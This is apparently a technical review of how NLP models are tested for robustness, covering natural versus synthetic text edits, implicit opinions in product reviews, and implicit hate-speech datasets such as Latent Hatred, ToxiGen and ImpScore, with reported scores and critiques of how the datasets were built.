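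Natural edits represent only the process that produced them. Wikipedia's editors mostly improve paragraphs that were already readable, so real Wikipedia edits may resemble customer emails, for example, less than well-simulated typing errors do.

### Broken words, speech transcripts and search queries

Three studies from 2026 examine other kinds of damage that text suffers in practice, though only one of them uses damage that occurred naturally.

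Text recovered from scanned pages often has stray spaces inside words, such as "int er nation al". In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) imitated this by inserting spaces at random, at eleven rates ranging from no added spaces to a space between every pair of adjacent letters. The models received two versions of a long document and had to list the lines missing from one version or, in a second task, the lines added to it. The documents were contracts, code changes and collections of maths problems.

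Scores for Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku fell to a minimum at moderate rates of damage, then partly recovered as the text approached complete separation, even though one would expect more damage to lower scores. The other three model families showed no such recovery. Grok 4.1 Fast mostly declined, Qwen3-Plus was erratic, and DeepSeek-V3 did poorly throughout.

Tong and colleagues suggest that the dip arises from how text is split into tokens. A model receives clean text as familiar words and word parts, and fully separated text as single letters, and it can compare documents in either form. Moderately damaged text is an irregular mixture of the two. A more regular pattern, with a space only after the first letter of a word, greatly reduced the dip on contracts and maths, which supports this explanation. Showing Gemini three worked examples did not remove the dip. The dip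 also depends on the task, since GPT-5.2 and Claude solved single maths problems almost perfectly at every level of damage.

The paper describes moderate damage as typical of scanned text, but it used a program to insert the spaces rather than taking them from real scans. The rates are also severe. A ten-letter word has nine places for a space, so even at the lowest rate of 10%, it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of staying whole. A scan that broke most of its long words would be unusually bad. The experiment shows that testing only clean and ruined text can miss the worst case, but it doesn't show how damaged real scans are.

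In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) used real noise from automatic transcripts of Bangla television news. They had people mark the words that report an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and the type of event. They also added simulated typing errors to between 10% and 40% of the words in clean newspaper sentences. The table shows results for three models trained only on clean text. Scores are F1 averaged over event types, and the average loss gives equal weight to transcripts and typos.

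| Model | Clean news | Real transcripts | Simulated typos | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 14.6 |
| XLM-R Large | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 2.7 |

BanglaBERT Large lost 14.6 points. It was the strongest model on clean sentences according to the paper's text, although the paper's table puts XLM-R Large slightly higher. XLM-R was more accurate than Llama on both kinds of noisy text, even though Llama lost far less and so looks the most robust. The scoring counts against Llama, however, because it requires the exact boundaries of each event word.

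BanglaBERT is slightly ahead of the other encoder on real transcripts but 11 points behind it on simulated typos, so a test using only typos would badly misrepresent how the two compare on transcripts. Training on transcripts as well as clean text raised BanglaBERT's score on transcripts from 58.3 to 69.4, but its score on typos only from 50.3 to 52.4.

The effect of natural noise is harder to isolate, however, because the transcripts are different sentences from the newspaper ones, with spoken vocabulary and dialect forms. The losses on them therefore reflect both transcription errors and a change of style. The typos were added to the same sentences that the models had seen clean, so the whole loss is due to the typos.

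Search queries are short, so when one word changes, few others remain to convey the meaning. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested dense retrievers, programs that turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents closest to the query. They altered queries in five ways and measured how much the quality of the top ten results fell. On MS MARCO, whose queries average 6 words, a single misspelling lowered the score of Contriever, an older encoder, by about 42%, but lowered the scores of general-purpose retrievers built on large language models by only 6% to 12%. A single synonym lowered every model's score by 22% to 27%. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words. The researchers think length partly explains this difference, since longer queries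 have more redundancy.

These variations imitate what users type, but programs generated all of them. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a word with a synonym turns "when did the apple iphone se come out" into a query ending in "arriving out", which hardly anyone would type. Some of the performance loss from synonyms may therefore come from queries that no longer make sense.

### Worst cases and likely cases

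Adversarial attacks and natural changes differ in more than realism. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that they measure different quantities. Adversarial robustness is the distance from an input x to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Robustness to real-world changes is a probability,

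R(x) = 1 − P(f(x + e) ≠ f(x)),

where f is the model and e is a change drawn at random from those likely to occur in use. (As with output consistency, it doesn't matter whether the original answer was right.)

The probability that a real change to an input causes a failure depends on more than the distance to the nearest failure. An input with one failure very close by and none in any other direction may be at less risk than an input whose nearest failure is further away but which has failures all around it. Real changes are also more likely in some directions than in others, so the risk can differ between two inputs that are equally far from a failure.

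An example from text, with invented figures, shows how the order can reverse. Suppose two reviews each have 1,000 possible one-word changes. One of these changes the model's answer on review A. No single change does so on review B, but 10% of all pairs of changes do. An attack needs one edit for A and two for B, so the model looks more robust on B. If ordinary typing introduces two random changes per review, however, the model fails on A only when one of them is the critical change, which happens 0.2% of the time. It fails on B 10% of the time, which is 50 times as often.

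Scher and Trügler found partly different rankings when they calculated both quantities for classifiers of iris flowers and radar signals. Each input has a few dozen numbers at most, so they could test 10,000 random changes to each one. They warn that this sampling stops working for inputs with many dimensions, which would include text. They also had to assume what the real changes looked like, and on the iris data a different assumption gave different results.

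*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) objected that attacks are worst cases that seldom occur in real use. This is a good objection when changes happen by accident, but spammers and fraudsters look for worst cases on purpose. For a spam filter, how small a change can cause a failure may matter more than how likely an accidental change is to cause one.

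### The case for synthetic edits

Synthetic edits let a tester change one thing at a time, keep track of the correct answer and include phenomena that natural data rarely contains. In *FLUKE*, for example, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 17 types of small edit, from misspellings to Singaporean English, with about 100 items per type for each task. For the four classification tasks, people first rejected edits that were clumsy or missed their purpose. They then labelled the rest without seeing the original label, since adding a word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer.

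The score is the share of items on which a model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so lower is better. Unlike in the SQuAD averages, changes in opposite directions do not cancel out. The table gives averages over eight models for working out whom a pronoun refers to, and over five models for maths problems and for following instructions.

| Edit | Example | Pronouns | Maths | Instructions |
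|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "fantastic" to "fantstic" | 5.5% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Casual style | "a child suffer" to "a kid suffer" | 15.8% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Passive voice | "Billy beat Tommy" to "Tommy was beaten by Billy" | 26.2% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Negation | "afraid" to "seldom afraid" | 24.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% |

Fluent edits generally did more harm than misspellings, so a robustness test made only of typos would miss most of these failures. Using a larger model does not necessarily fix them. Between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, instability on maths problems fell from 10% to 2% for misspellings, but only from 22% to 18% for negation. Negation differs slightly from the other tests, though, because it often changes the correct answer, and the model's answer then has to change too.

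A collection of natural edits would need to be huge to contain 100 double negations, and it would mix them with other changes. But FLUKE can't be used to estimate how often any of these edits occurs. To be sure of the sentiment labels, Otmakhova and colleagues also dropped every edited sentence that annotators called neutral. Some of these probably expressed an opinion indirectly, like some of the neutral sentences missing from SST-2.

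Without such checks, the labels of synthetic edits are less certain than they seem. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), people compared prompts with versions that a program had altered. The core content survived in 88% of prompts at the lowest rate of typos, 63% at the highest, and only 60% to 73% of rewrites that imitated people writing English as a second language. The figure for encoder failures in the Wikipedia study, 86%, is higher than most of these.

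Training on synthetic edits can still help models handle natural ones. When Wu and colleagues retrained encoders on passages with synthetic edits, such as swapped letters and deleted words, the models often performed better on passages with real Wikipedia edits. In some cases they improved more than models retrained on real edits.

A tester could also combine the two kinds of data in one estimate, using natural text for the shares v_g in the weighting identity (how often each kind of error occurs) and synthetic edits for enough examples to measure accuracy on each kind. This works only if a synthetic error is as hard for the model as a real one of the same kind, which is doubtful even for spelling. In Moradi and Samwald's experiments, BERT scored 90.4 on a question-sorting task, 76 to 79 after random changes to letters, and 58.4 when a program inserted misspellings from Wikipedia's list of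 common ones. The last score may be lower simply because the program replaces any word on the list and so may have changed more words. But a tester who used random typos in place of real ones could overestimate the model's score by about 20 points.

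## Product reviews that imply an opinion without stating it

Using the weighting identity requires a model's accuracy on each kind of text and the share of each kind. Researchers have published both figures for implied opinions in restaurant and laptop reviews from SemEval-2014, part of a series of shared tasks in which research teams test their systems on the same data.

The task is aspect-based sentiment analysis. A model receives a sentence and something named in it (the aspect), such as a laptop's battery, and decides whether the writer's attitude to that aspect is positive, negative or neutral. The answer can differ between aspects of the same sentence. For example, "Great food but the service is dreadful" is positive about the food and negative about the service.

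A reviewer can also convey an attitude by reporting a fact. Li, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training*, give the examples "The waiter poured water on my hand and walked away" and "The battery life is probably an hour". Neither contains a word like "bad", and a reader needs to know how long laptop batteries usually last to recognize the second as a complaint.

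### Splitting the reviews by opinion words

Li and colleagues built their split from the opinion words that Fan and colleagues had marked for each aspect in 2019. They matched those marks to the original data, then checked the remaining items by hand for opinion words about the aspect. The items without any became the implicit part.

Items that imply an opinion without stating it make up 27.47% of the restaurant data and 30.09% of the laptop data across the training and test sets. An item is a sentence paired with one aspect, so a sentence with three aspects counts three times. The accuracy figures come from the test items alone, where the shares are lower, at 23.84% for restaurants (267 of 1,120) and 27.27% for laptops (174 of 638), according to Ouyang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Explicit Sentiment Augmentations*.

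| Model | Restaurant, explicit | Restaurant, implicit | Laptop, explicit | Laptop, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAE-LSTM (2016) | 84.2% | 53.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% |
| BERT | 92.7% | 63.7% | 82.3% | 68.4% |
| BERT with SCAPT | 94.4% | 72.3% | 84.7% | 77.6% |

ATAE-LSTM, a recurrent network, did little better than guessing among three answers on the implicit laptop items. SCAPT, Li and colleagues' own method, first trains the model on sentences from five-star and one-star reviews, about 1.56 million from Yelp for restaurants and 0.51 million from Amazon for laptops. It labels each sentence with the overall sentiment of its review, so an implied complaint in a one-star review gets a negative label without anyone interpreting it. SCAPT raised BERT's accuracy by about 9 points on implicit items and about 2 on explicit ones.

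### The score at other implicit shares

For BERT with SCAPT on restaurant reviews, the weighted average at the test set's implicit share is

0.7616 × 94.37 + 0.2384 × 72.28 ≈ 89.1,

which matches the published overall accuracy of 89.11%. The next table repeats the calculation with implicit shares of 10% and 60%. These two shares are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements of any real body of text.

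| Model | Reviews | 10% implicit | Test set's share | 60% implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAE-LSTM | restaurant | 81.1% | 76.9% | 65.9% |
| BERT | restaurant | 89.8% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| BERT with SCAPT | restaurant | 92.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| ATAE-LSTM | laptop | 71.9% | 65.4% | 53.0% |
| BERT | laptop | 80.9% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| BERT with SCAPT | laptop | 84.0% | 82.8% | 80.4% |

Raising the share of implicit opinions from 10% to 60% lowers the best model's score by 11 points on restaurant reviews but by less than 4 on laptop reviews, where its accuracies on implicit and explicit opinions are closer together. On restaurant reviews, SCAPT adds 2.3 points when 10% of opinions are implicit and 5.8 points when 60% are.

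The share of implicit items can even change which model scores higher. In *Causal Intervention Improves Implicit Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to depend less on opinion words by making it give compatible answers on randomly altered copies of each sentence. Their model, ISAIV, scored 92.5% on explicit restaurant items and 69.7% on implicit ones. BERT-ADA, a version of BERT with extra training on review text, scored 94.1% and 65.9%. (Wang and colleagues label these scores F1, but they are evidently accuracies, because ISAIV's two figures average exactly to its overall accuracy.) BERT-ADA leads by 0.4 points at the test set's implicit share, but would tie with ISAIV if about 30% of items were implicit and trail by 1.6 points if 60% were. However, the models differ by only ten implicit items, so the tie might fall at a different share in another sample of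 reviews.

All of this assumes that implied opinions in the target text are as hard as the items in the implicit part, and there are reasons to doubt that.

### What the implicit part contains

A sentence without an opinion word may imply an opinion or express none. Li and colleagues define implicit sentiment as having a clear polarity, but their procedure checks only for opinion words. Nguyen, Luu and Dang (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning Augmentation in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, discuss an item that only lists lasagna, fettuccine Alfredo and chicken parmigiana among a restaurant's entrees. The correct answer for the chicken is "neutral", and the item implies no opinion.

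There could be many neutral items like this. The restaurant test set has 196 neutral items, compared with 267 implicit ones. The laptop test set has either 128 or 169 neutral items, because Li and colleagues' neutral count is the negative count in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020), and vice versa. If no neutral item had an opinion word, neutral items would make up almost three quarters of the restaurant implicit part and at least as much of the laptop one. The share is lower if some neutral items have marked opinion words, but Li and colleagues don't break the implicit part down by label. Some of the gap between explicit and implicit accuracy may therefore come from models labelling neutral items as positive or negative. In that case, the gap would be a poor guide to how models perform on emails full of hinted complaints.

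The CLIPEval dataset is a useful comparison because all of its sentences are implicit. Russo, Caselli and Strapparava (2015, *SemEval-2015 Task 9*) built it from descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events that psychologists had collected. It has 1,280 training sentences and 371 test sentences, of which 72 are neutral. When Wang and colleagues trained the same type of BERT model on all three datasets, it scored 87.1% on CLIPEval, 64.0% on the implicit restaurant items and 69.7% on the implicit laptop items.

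Text without opinion words isn't always hard for BERT, though it was hard for some older systems. A 2015 system based on information retrieval scored 56% on CLIPEval. Several things may make CLIPEval easier than the review data. People's judgements of the psychologists' events converge, which would exclude many ambiguous cases. Every training sentence is implicit, so a model can't learn to rely on opinion words. The model also doesn't have to work out which of several aspects an opinion is about.

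Wang and colleagues' examples suggest that this last difference matters. In one review, the food was "definitely good" but the customer "just couldn't justify it for the price". BERT classified the opinion of the price as positive, presumably because of the praise for the food. The opinion about the price is implicit, but the item is difficult because of the explicit opinion about the food. BERT also classified "The steak melted in my mouth" as negative. In the training data, 83% of the aspects that appeared with "melted" were negative, perhaps because melting is usually undesirable in laptops and ice cream.

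Other datasets record which terms a review leaves out. In the ACOS restaurant and laptop datasets, annotators record the aspect, its category, the opinion term and the sentiment, and write "null" for an aspect or opinion term that isn't in the text. *iACOS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Looks nice and the surface is smooth, but certain apps take seconds to respond". The praise for the product's looks has an opinion term, "nice", but no aspect term, while the complaint about the apps has an aspect term but no opinion term. Only the complaint requires the reader to infer an opinion, so a tester who counts every "null" as an implied opinion will overestimate the share of implied opinions.

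Some datasets leave out implied opinions. *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2025) covers four extraction tasks, and the datasets for one of them, ASTE, contain no implicit elements, so reweighting their examples can't make up for the omission.

### Large language models on the implicit part

Nguyen and colleagues compared prompted language models with models fine-tuned for the task. They report accuracy on all items and on the implicit items, and the explicit accuracies in the table are calculated from these. The first two models received no worked examples. The figures for RVISA, a 2025 method for training a model to reason about implicit sentiment, come from earlier work.

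| Model | Restaurant, explicit | Restaurant, implicit | Laptop, explicit | Laptop, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.6% | 71.2% | 86.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.5% | 70.4% | 84.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 75.3% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) with RVISA | 94.5% | 82.0% | 86.2% | 88.0% |

On laptop reviews, the best fine-tuned model now does slightly better on implicit items than on explicit ones. On restaurant reviews, it still scores more than 12 points lower on implicit items. GPT-4o's gap on restaurant reviews is 22 points, the same as that of BERT with SCAPT in 2021. The comparison includes only older prompted models and none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't show whether the gap persists for those. The implicit parts are also small, so each accuracy on them has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points. Nguyen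 and colleagues' Gemma model trails RVISA by almost 7 points on both implicit parts, although they describe it as on a par with the 11-billion-parameter models.

Step-by-step reasoning mostly made models worse at inferring unstated opinions. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering lowered its accuracy on implicit restaurant reviews from 71.2% to 68.9% and made no difference on implicit laptop reviews. Gemini lost 2.6 points on implicit restaurant reviews and 6.9 on implicit laptop reviews. When the researchers gave Gemma-7B explanations written by GPT-4o, its accuracy on implicit laptop reviews fell from 81.1% to 76.0%. Its accuracy on implicit restaurant reviews also fell slightly, even though its overall restaurant accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

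The labels seem partly responsible for the errors. Annotators marked the statement "No installation disk (DVD) is included" in one laptop review as neutral. GPT-4o explained that a missing disk is inconvenient, and Gemma then answered "negative". Many human readers would agree with that answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model made this type of mistake on neutral laptop items much more often with explanations than without them.

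This may also be why GPT-4o matches the fine-tuned Gemma on explicit restaurant items but not on implicit ones. Fine-tuning teaches a model where these annotators drew the line between a neutral fact and a complaint, which a prompted model has to infer. If so, part of GPT-4o's gap comes from the annotators' labelling convention, and a company whose staff would treat the missing disk as a complaint might prefer GPT-4o's answers. Relabelling the implicit items with several new annotators would show how much of the gap the convention explains.

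*Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap for a method that samples 20 chains of reasoning, groups similar ones and weighs their answers. With a 253-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored an F1 of 94.6 on all restaurant items and 71.6 on the implicit ones. These figures need some caution because they fit together poorly. If they were accuracies on Li and colleagues' test set, even a perfect score on the explicit items would bring the overall score to only 93.2, though F1 doesn't have to average in this way. Elsewhere the paper gives the same model an implicit score of 90.17, which looks like a copying error because it is identical to the model's score on all restaurant items after adversarial edits.

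### Robustness tests that leave out implied opinions

The best-known robustness test for this task is ARTS, which Xing and colleagues made from the same SemEval reviews. It alters sentences in three ways. From "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", with the burgers as the aspect, a program produces

- "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", which reverses the opinion of the burgers,
- "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", which reverses the opinion of everything else, and
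- a longer sentence that adds a complaint about the service.

An item counts as correct only if the model answers the original and every altered version correctly. On restaurant reviews, this rule lowered the accuracy of the most robust of the nine models that Xing and colleagues tested from 86.7% to 59.3%. In a later test, BERT with SCAPT dropped only from 89.1% to 80.1%. It also did better on implied opinions, but these totals don't show whether that is connected to its robustness.

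To reverse an opinion, the program swaps the marked opinion word for its opposite or adds "not". When the opinion is implied, there is no opinion word to swap. Xing and colleagues cite "a 2-hour wait" as an example that is too difficult for the program to alter. A person could change it to "a 2-minute wait", but that edit requires knowing how long people expect to wait for a table.

ARTS seems to reverse the target opinion in almost none of the implicit items. Its program reversed the opinion in 846 of the 1,120 restaurant items and 466 of the 638 laptop items, as calculated from the printed totals and percentages. That leaves out 274 and 172 items, close to the 267 and 174 in Li and colleagues' implicit parts. Both teams relied on Fan and colleagues' marks, so the items left out are probably mostly the implicit ones. ARTS does add distracting complaints or praise to every item, but Xing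 and colleagues don't report results for the implicit ones separately.

The later tests don't score implied opinions separately either. Li and colleagues give ARTS scores only for whole test sets, although their own split would have let them separate reviews that imply an opinion from those that state one. Wang and colleagues also give only overall scores for a related set of altered reviews, as does the 2025 work on causal prompting for its adversarial edits.

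*Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025) reports separate results for reviews that state an opinion and reviews that only imply one. Zheng, Zhao and Li swapped adjacent words throughout SemEval reviews and measured how well each model's answers before and after the swaps agreed. They tested three sizes of Gemma-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Average agreement was 0.67 when the opinion was stated and 0.54 when it was implied, apparently on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The largest Gemma model scored 0.80 and 0.61.

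Zheng and colleagues preferred long reviews and required at least two aspects and two changes of sentiment, so the sample was not typical. The models had to judge the overall sentiment. Lower agreement is not necessarily a fault. "Dreadful" still signals a complaint when the words around it are reordered, but the story of the waiter and the water makes little sense once its words are out of order. A model that used the story's meaning might well change its answer, while one that relied only on opinion words would appear more robust. Testing robustness on implied opinions therefore requires edits that preserve the reported fact, such as a careful paraphrase, or edits that deliberately change it, such as changing one hour of battery life to ten.

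## Hate speech and bias tests that replace explicit words with indirect cues

Unlike a reviewer who mentions a two-hour wait, people who post hate speech often have a reason to hide what they mean. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) point out that coded language can get past keyword filters and lets the writer deny having meant any harm.

Filtering also raises the share of indirect posts among the hateful posts that remain. Suppose half of a site's hateful posts contain a slur and a filter deletes 90% of the posts with slurs. Posts without slurs then make up 50/55, or 91%, of the hateful posts still online, so a detector applied after the filter is used mostly on indirect text.

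### What a keyword search collects

Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, estimate that hate speech and other offensive language make up less than 3% of social media content. Because a random sample would contain few examples, researchers usually search for slurs and other words likely to appear in hate speech, or collect posts from users known for it.

ElSherief and colleagues found explicit terms (swear words or slurs) in 69.8% of the hateful posts in Davidson, a Twitter dataset from 2017, and in 73.9% of those in Founta, another from 2018.

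A classifier that flags explicit words will do well on posts that were collected by searching for those words. It may also learn to flag any mention of a minority. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in one dataset are toxic, so a classifier can score well on it without telling prejudice from a neutral remark. Some shortcuts have nothing to do with hate. According to Yin and Zubiaga, "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with hate speech in the 2016 Waseem dataset. Two users wrote 65% of its hateful tweets, and tweets from both appear in the training and test sets.

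A model that relies on these shortcuts can still score well on an in-domain test, because the test posts come from the same search as the training posts. When researchers tested BERT on other datasets, its macro F1 (a score that gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight) fell by 2 to 30 points, and some older networks lost more than 30. Some of the drop comes from differences in labeling rules, since a model that learned one dataset's rule perfectly would still lose points under another's. Waseem's annotators counted the use of a racist or sexist slur as hateful, while Davidson's were told that an offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech.

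Yin and Zubiaga also describe a 2020 dataset with separate labels for explicit and implicit abuse. The best model on it recognised 51% of the explicit abuse and 10% of the implicit abuse. (It may have labelled some of the rest as explicit, which would matter less to a moderator.)

### Latent Hatred

ElSherief and colleagues started from hate groups instead of slurs. They chose the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each of eight ideological clusters of US hate groups and collected 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. They still filtered by keyword, keeping tweets that contained at least one of the 25 words most typical of each ideology. They then discarded tweets that an existing classifier, HateSonar, labeled offensive, and tweets that contained a word from two lists of slurs and swear words.

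Crowd workers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful. Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit ones into six categories. Three categories were small, so the researchers added tweets selected by a BERT classifier and posts from two other datasets. The resulting Implicit Hate Corpus has 22,584 posts. The table leaves out a small "other" category. Its last column gives the share of posts that the best baseline, a version of BERT, misclassified as harmless.

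| Category | Example, paraphrased | Posts before expansion | Posts after | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | complains that "Black lives matter" is racist towards white people | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement | praises Hitler and predicts that Germans will rise again | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | asks the Black residents of a city to stop killing each other | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
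| Inferiority | finds it no coincidence that the best places to live are mostly white | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | expresses mock horror that Disney will have to hire Americans | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats | demands an end to all non-white immigration | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

The model missed few of the ironic posts, although irony is reputed to be hard to detect. This may be because over 80% of the ironic posts, like over 90% of the threats, came from the expansion, which used a classifier to find examples. ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge that examples found this way may be easier.

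The expansion also lowers the average of the six miss rates, from 28% when weighted by the original category sizes, which are closer to what the accounts posted, to 22% when weighted by the enlarged sizes.

The best baseline had an F1 of 70.4, compared with 64.4 for a simple classifier that counts words. The small difference suggests that vocabulary is still quite informative even without slurs. HateSonar scored only 43.8, but the researchers had already used it to remove tweets it classified as offensive, so its low score partly reflects how they built the corpus.

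Only 3.2% of the corpus's hateful posts contain swear words or slurs, so it can't show how well a model handles ordinary explicit abuse. Davidson's corpus has the opposite gap, with too little implicit hate speech.

### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues generated the ToxiGen dataset with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. For each of 13 minority groups, they collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences about the group and a similar set of subtly hateful ones. They prompted GPT-3 with samples from one set at a time to generate more of the same kind. ToxiGen has 274,186 statements, averaging 90 characters. About half the statements about each group are toxic, so the mention of a group doesn't predict the label.

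They produced 14,174 of the statements with ALICE, a method that sets GPT-3 against a hate-speech classifier. As GPT-3 writes, ALICE scores each possible next word by

½ log p(word, according to GPT-3) + ½ log p(wrong label, according to the classifier).

It therefore steers towards text that the classifier rates as harmless when the examples are hateful, and as hateful when the examples are harmless. As with AdvGLUE, a low score on such items doesn't show how often a classifier fails on ordinary posts.

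Human annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic statements they checked in ToxiGen to be hate speech. Training existing classifiers on ToxiGen's machine-generated text also improved their performance by 7% to 19% on three human-written datasets, which is good evidence that the generated text resembles real text in useful ways.

Hartvigsen and colleagues describe 98.2% of the statements as implicit, meaning only that they contain no swear words or slurs. For each of the seven datasets that also appear in ElSherief and colleagues' paper, the implicit share Hartvigsen and colleagues report is exactly 100% minus the share of hateful posts in which ElSherief and colleagues found expletives. Under this definition, a politely worded claim that some group is inferior counts as implicit, even though it states the prejudice openly.

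### ImpScore

*ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no label for implicitness with a scale. It defines implicitness as the distance between a sentence's literal and intended meanings. "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" is literally about the speaker but may be a complaint about noise, whereas "You are talking too loudly" makes the complaint directly.

ImpScore computes the distance in four steps.

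1. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns the sentence into a vector e of 768 numbers.
2. Two matrices turn e into two shorter vectors of 64 numbers each, h_s for the literal meaning and h_p for the intended one.
3. A third matrix, W, moves h_p into the same space as h_s.
4. The score is I = 1 − cos(h_s, h_p W). It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

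To train the matrices, Wang and colleagues assembled 56,290 pairs of an implicit sentence and an explicit version of it, from 13 datasets. They made as many mismatched pairs by swapping in the explicit sentence from another pair, which brought the total to 112,580. For each pair, training minimises

max(0, 0.5 − (I_implicit − I_explicit)),

which is zero once the implicit sentence scores at least 0.5 higher. A second penalty pushes the intended-meaning vectors of true pairs closer together than those of mismatched pairs. On pairs held back from training, the implicit sentence scored higher 95% of the time, with averages of 1.30 for implicit sentences and 0.51 for explicit ones.

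The penalty requires only that one sentence in each pair score higher, so any feature that separates the two can reduce it, whether or not it has to do with meaning. Length is one such feature. The implicit sentences average 109.5 characters and the explicit ones 66.9, with standard deviations of 70.7 and 45.5. If the lengths were independent and normally distributed, the implicit sentence would be the longer one with probability

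Φ(42.6 / √(70.7² + 45.5²)) ≈ 69%,

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Always picking the longer sentence would therefore be right about 70% of the time, so length could contribute to the score but can't account for 95% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues sorted the test pairs by length and found no significant decline in accuracy on longer ones. This shows that ImpScore also works on long sentences, but it doesn't show whether long sentences tend to get higher scores. In one of their examples, a parent's warning to follow the house rules "or there will be consequences" scores 0.90, while a question about whether parent and child are "on the same page about how things should be at home" scores 1.52. Both sentences have just over 70 characters, so length doesn't explain the difference in their scores.

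Style is another possible cue. In the pairs from *Latent Hatred*, the explicit sentence follows a fixed pattern, a group's name followed by a verb such as "are" or "do". ImpScore ranks 99% of those pairs correctly, but only 82% of the pairs from product reviews and 76% of those from one set of dialogues. (One "implicit" review comes from a customer who didn't go for the food and so can't comment on it, which implies no opinion at all.)

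The best evidence for ImpScore is a test on new sentences about everyday matters, such as asking a roommate to move out. Ten people and ImpScore ranked groups of four sentences from explicit to implicit. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse, ImpScore averaged 0.77 and the people averaged 0.82.

### Hate-speech datasets on the ImpScore scale

Among six hate-speech datasets, Adversarial had the highest average score. Davidson scored very low, as expected for a dataset that began with a list of slurs. ToxiGen also scored low, and Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because language models are less able than people to write indirectly. Another explanation is that ToxiGen's label rules out only swear words.

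Adversarial's first place means little, because the dataset supplied 25,193 of the 56,290 original pairs used to train ImpScore. Almost half of the training pairs therefore taught ImpScore to give Adversarial's implicit messages high scores. Davidson supplied no pairs, so its low score is a fairer test.

Wang and colleagues then divided the hateful sentences in three datasets into eight bands by score. They asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B whether each sentence was toxic, harmful or otherwise inappropriate, and checked whether OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, flagged it. On ToxiGen and DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool a classifier, the accuracy of all three systems fell steadily as the score rose and was very low in the highest bands.

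On Adversarial, the two language models improved again in the top band, from 1.75 to 2. Wang and colleagues found that many sentences in this band are near-duplicates that differ only in an adverb, such as "clearly" or "probably". Testing near-duplicates adds little information, so the rise may reflect a handful of sentences.

One of the repeated sentences defends a woman's freedom to wear what she likes. Few readers would call that hateful without more context, but a model that doesn't flag it is marked wrong. If, hypothetically, annotators wrongly marked 2% of the most explicit sentences and 30% of the most indirect ones as hateful, a flawless detector's accuracy would fall from 98% to 70% between those two bands. The test also had no sentences labelled harmless, so a model that labelled everything hateful would score 100% in every band. The steady decline on two datasets is probably real,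 but doubtful labels may exaggerate it. A better test would include harmless sentences of similar length and have several new annotators label every band.

### Newer models on unfamiliar datasets

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of the earlier failures were due to the models. The researchers fine-tuned embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search, on the Implicit Hate Corpus. They then tested them on three other datasets, including SBIC, a collection of social media posts labelled for offensiveness. The table gives macro F1 scores. LAHN is an earlier method, used here with RoBERTa, and Qwen3-8B is a text-generating model that the researchers fine-tuned for comparison. For the last row, they trained NV-Embed on each dataset's own training data.

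| Model | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Stella (1.5 billion parameters) | 79.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 80.2 |
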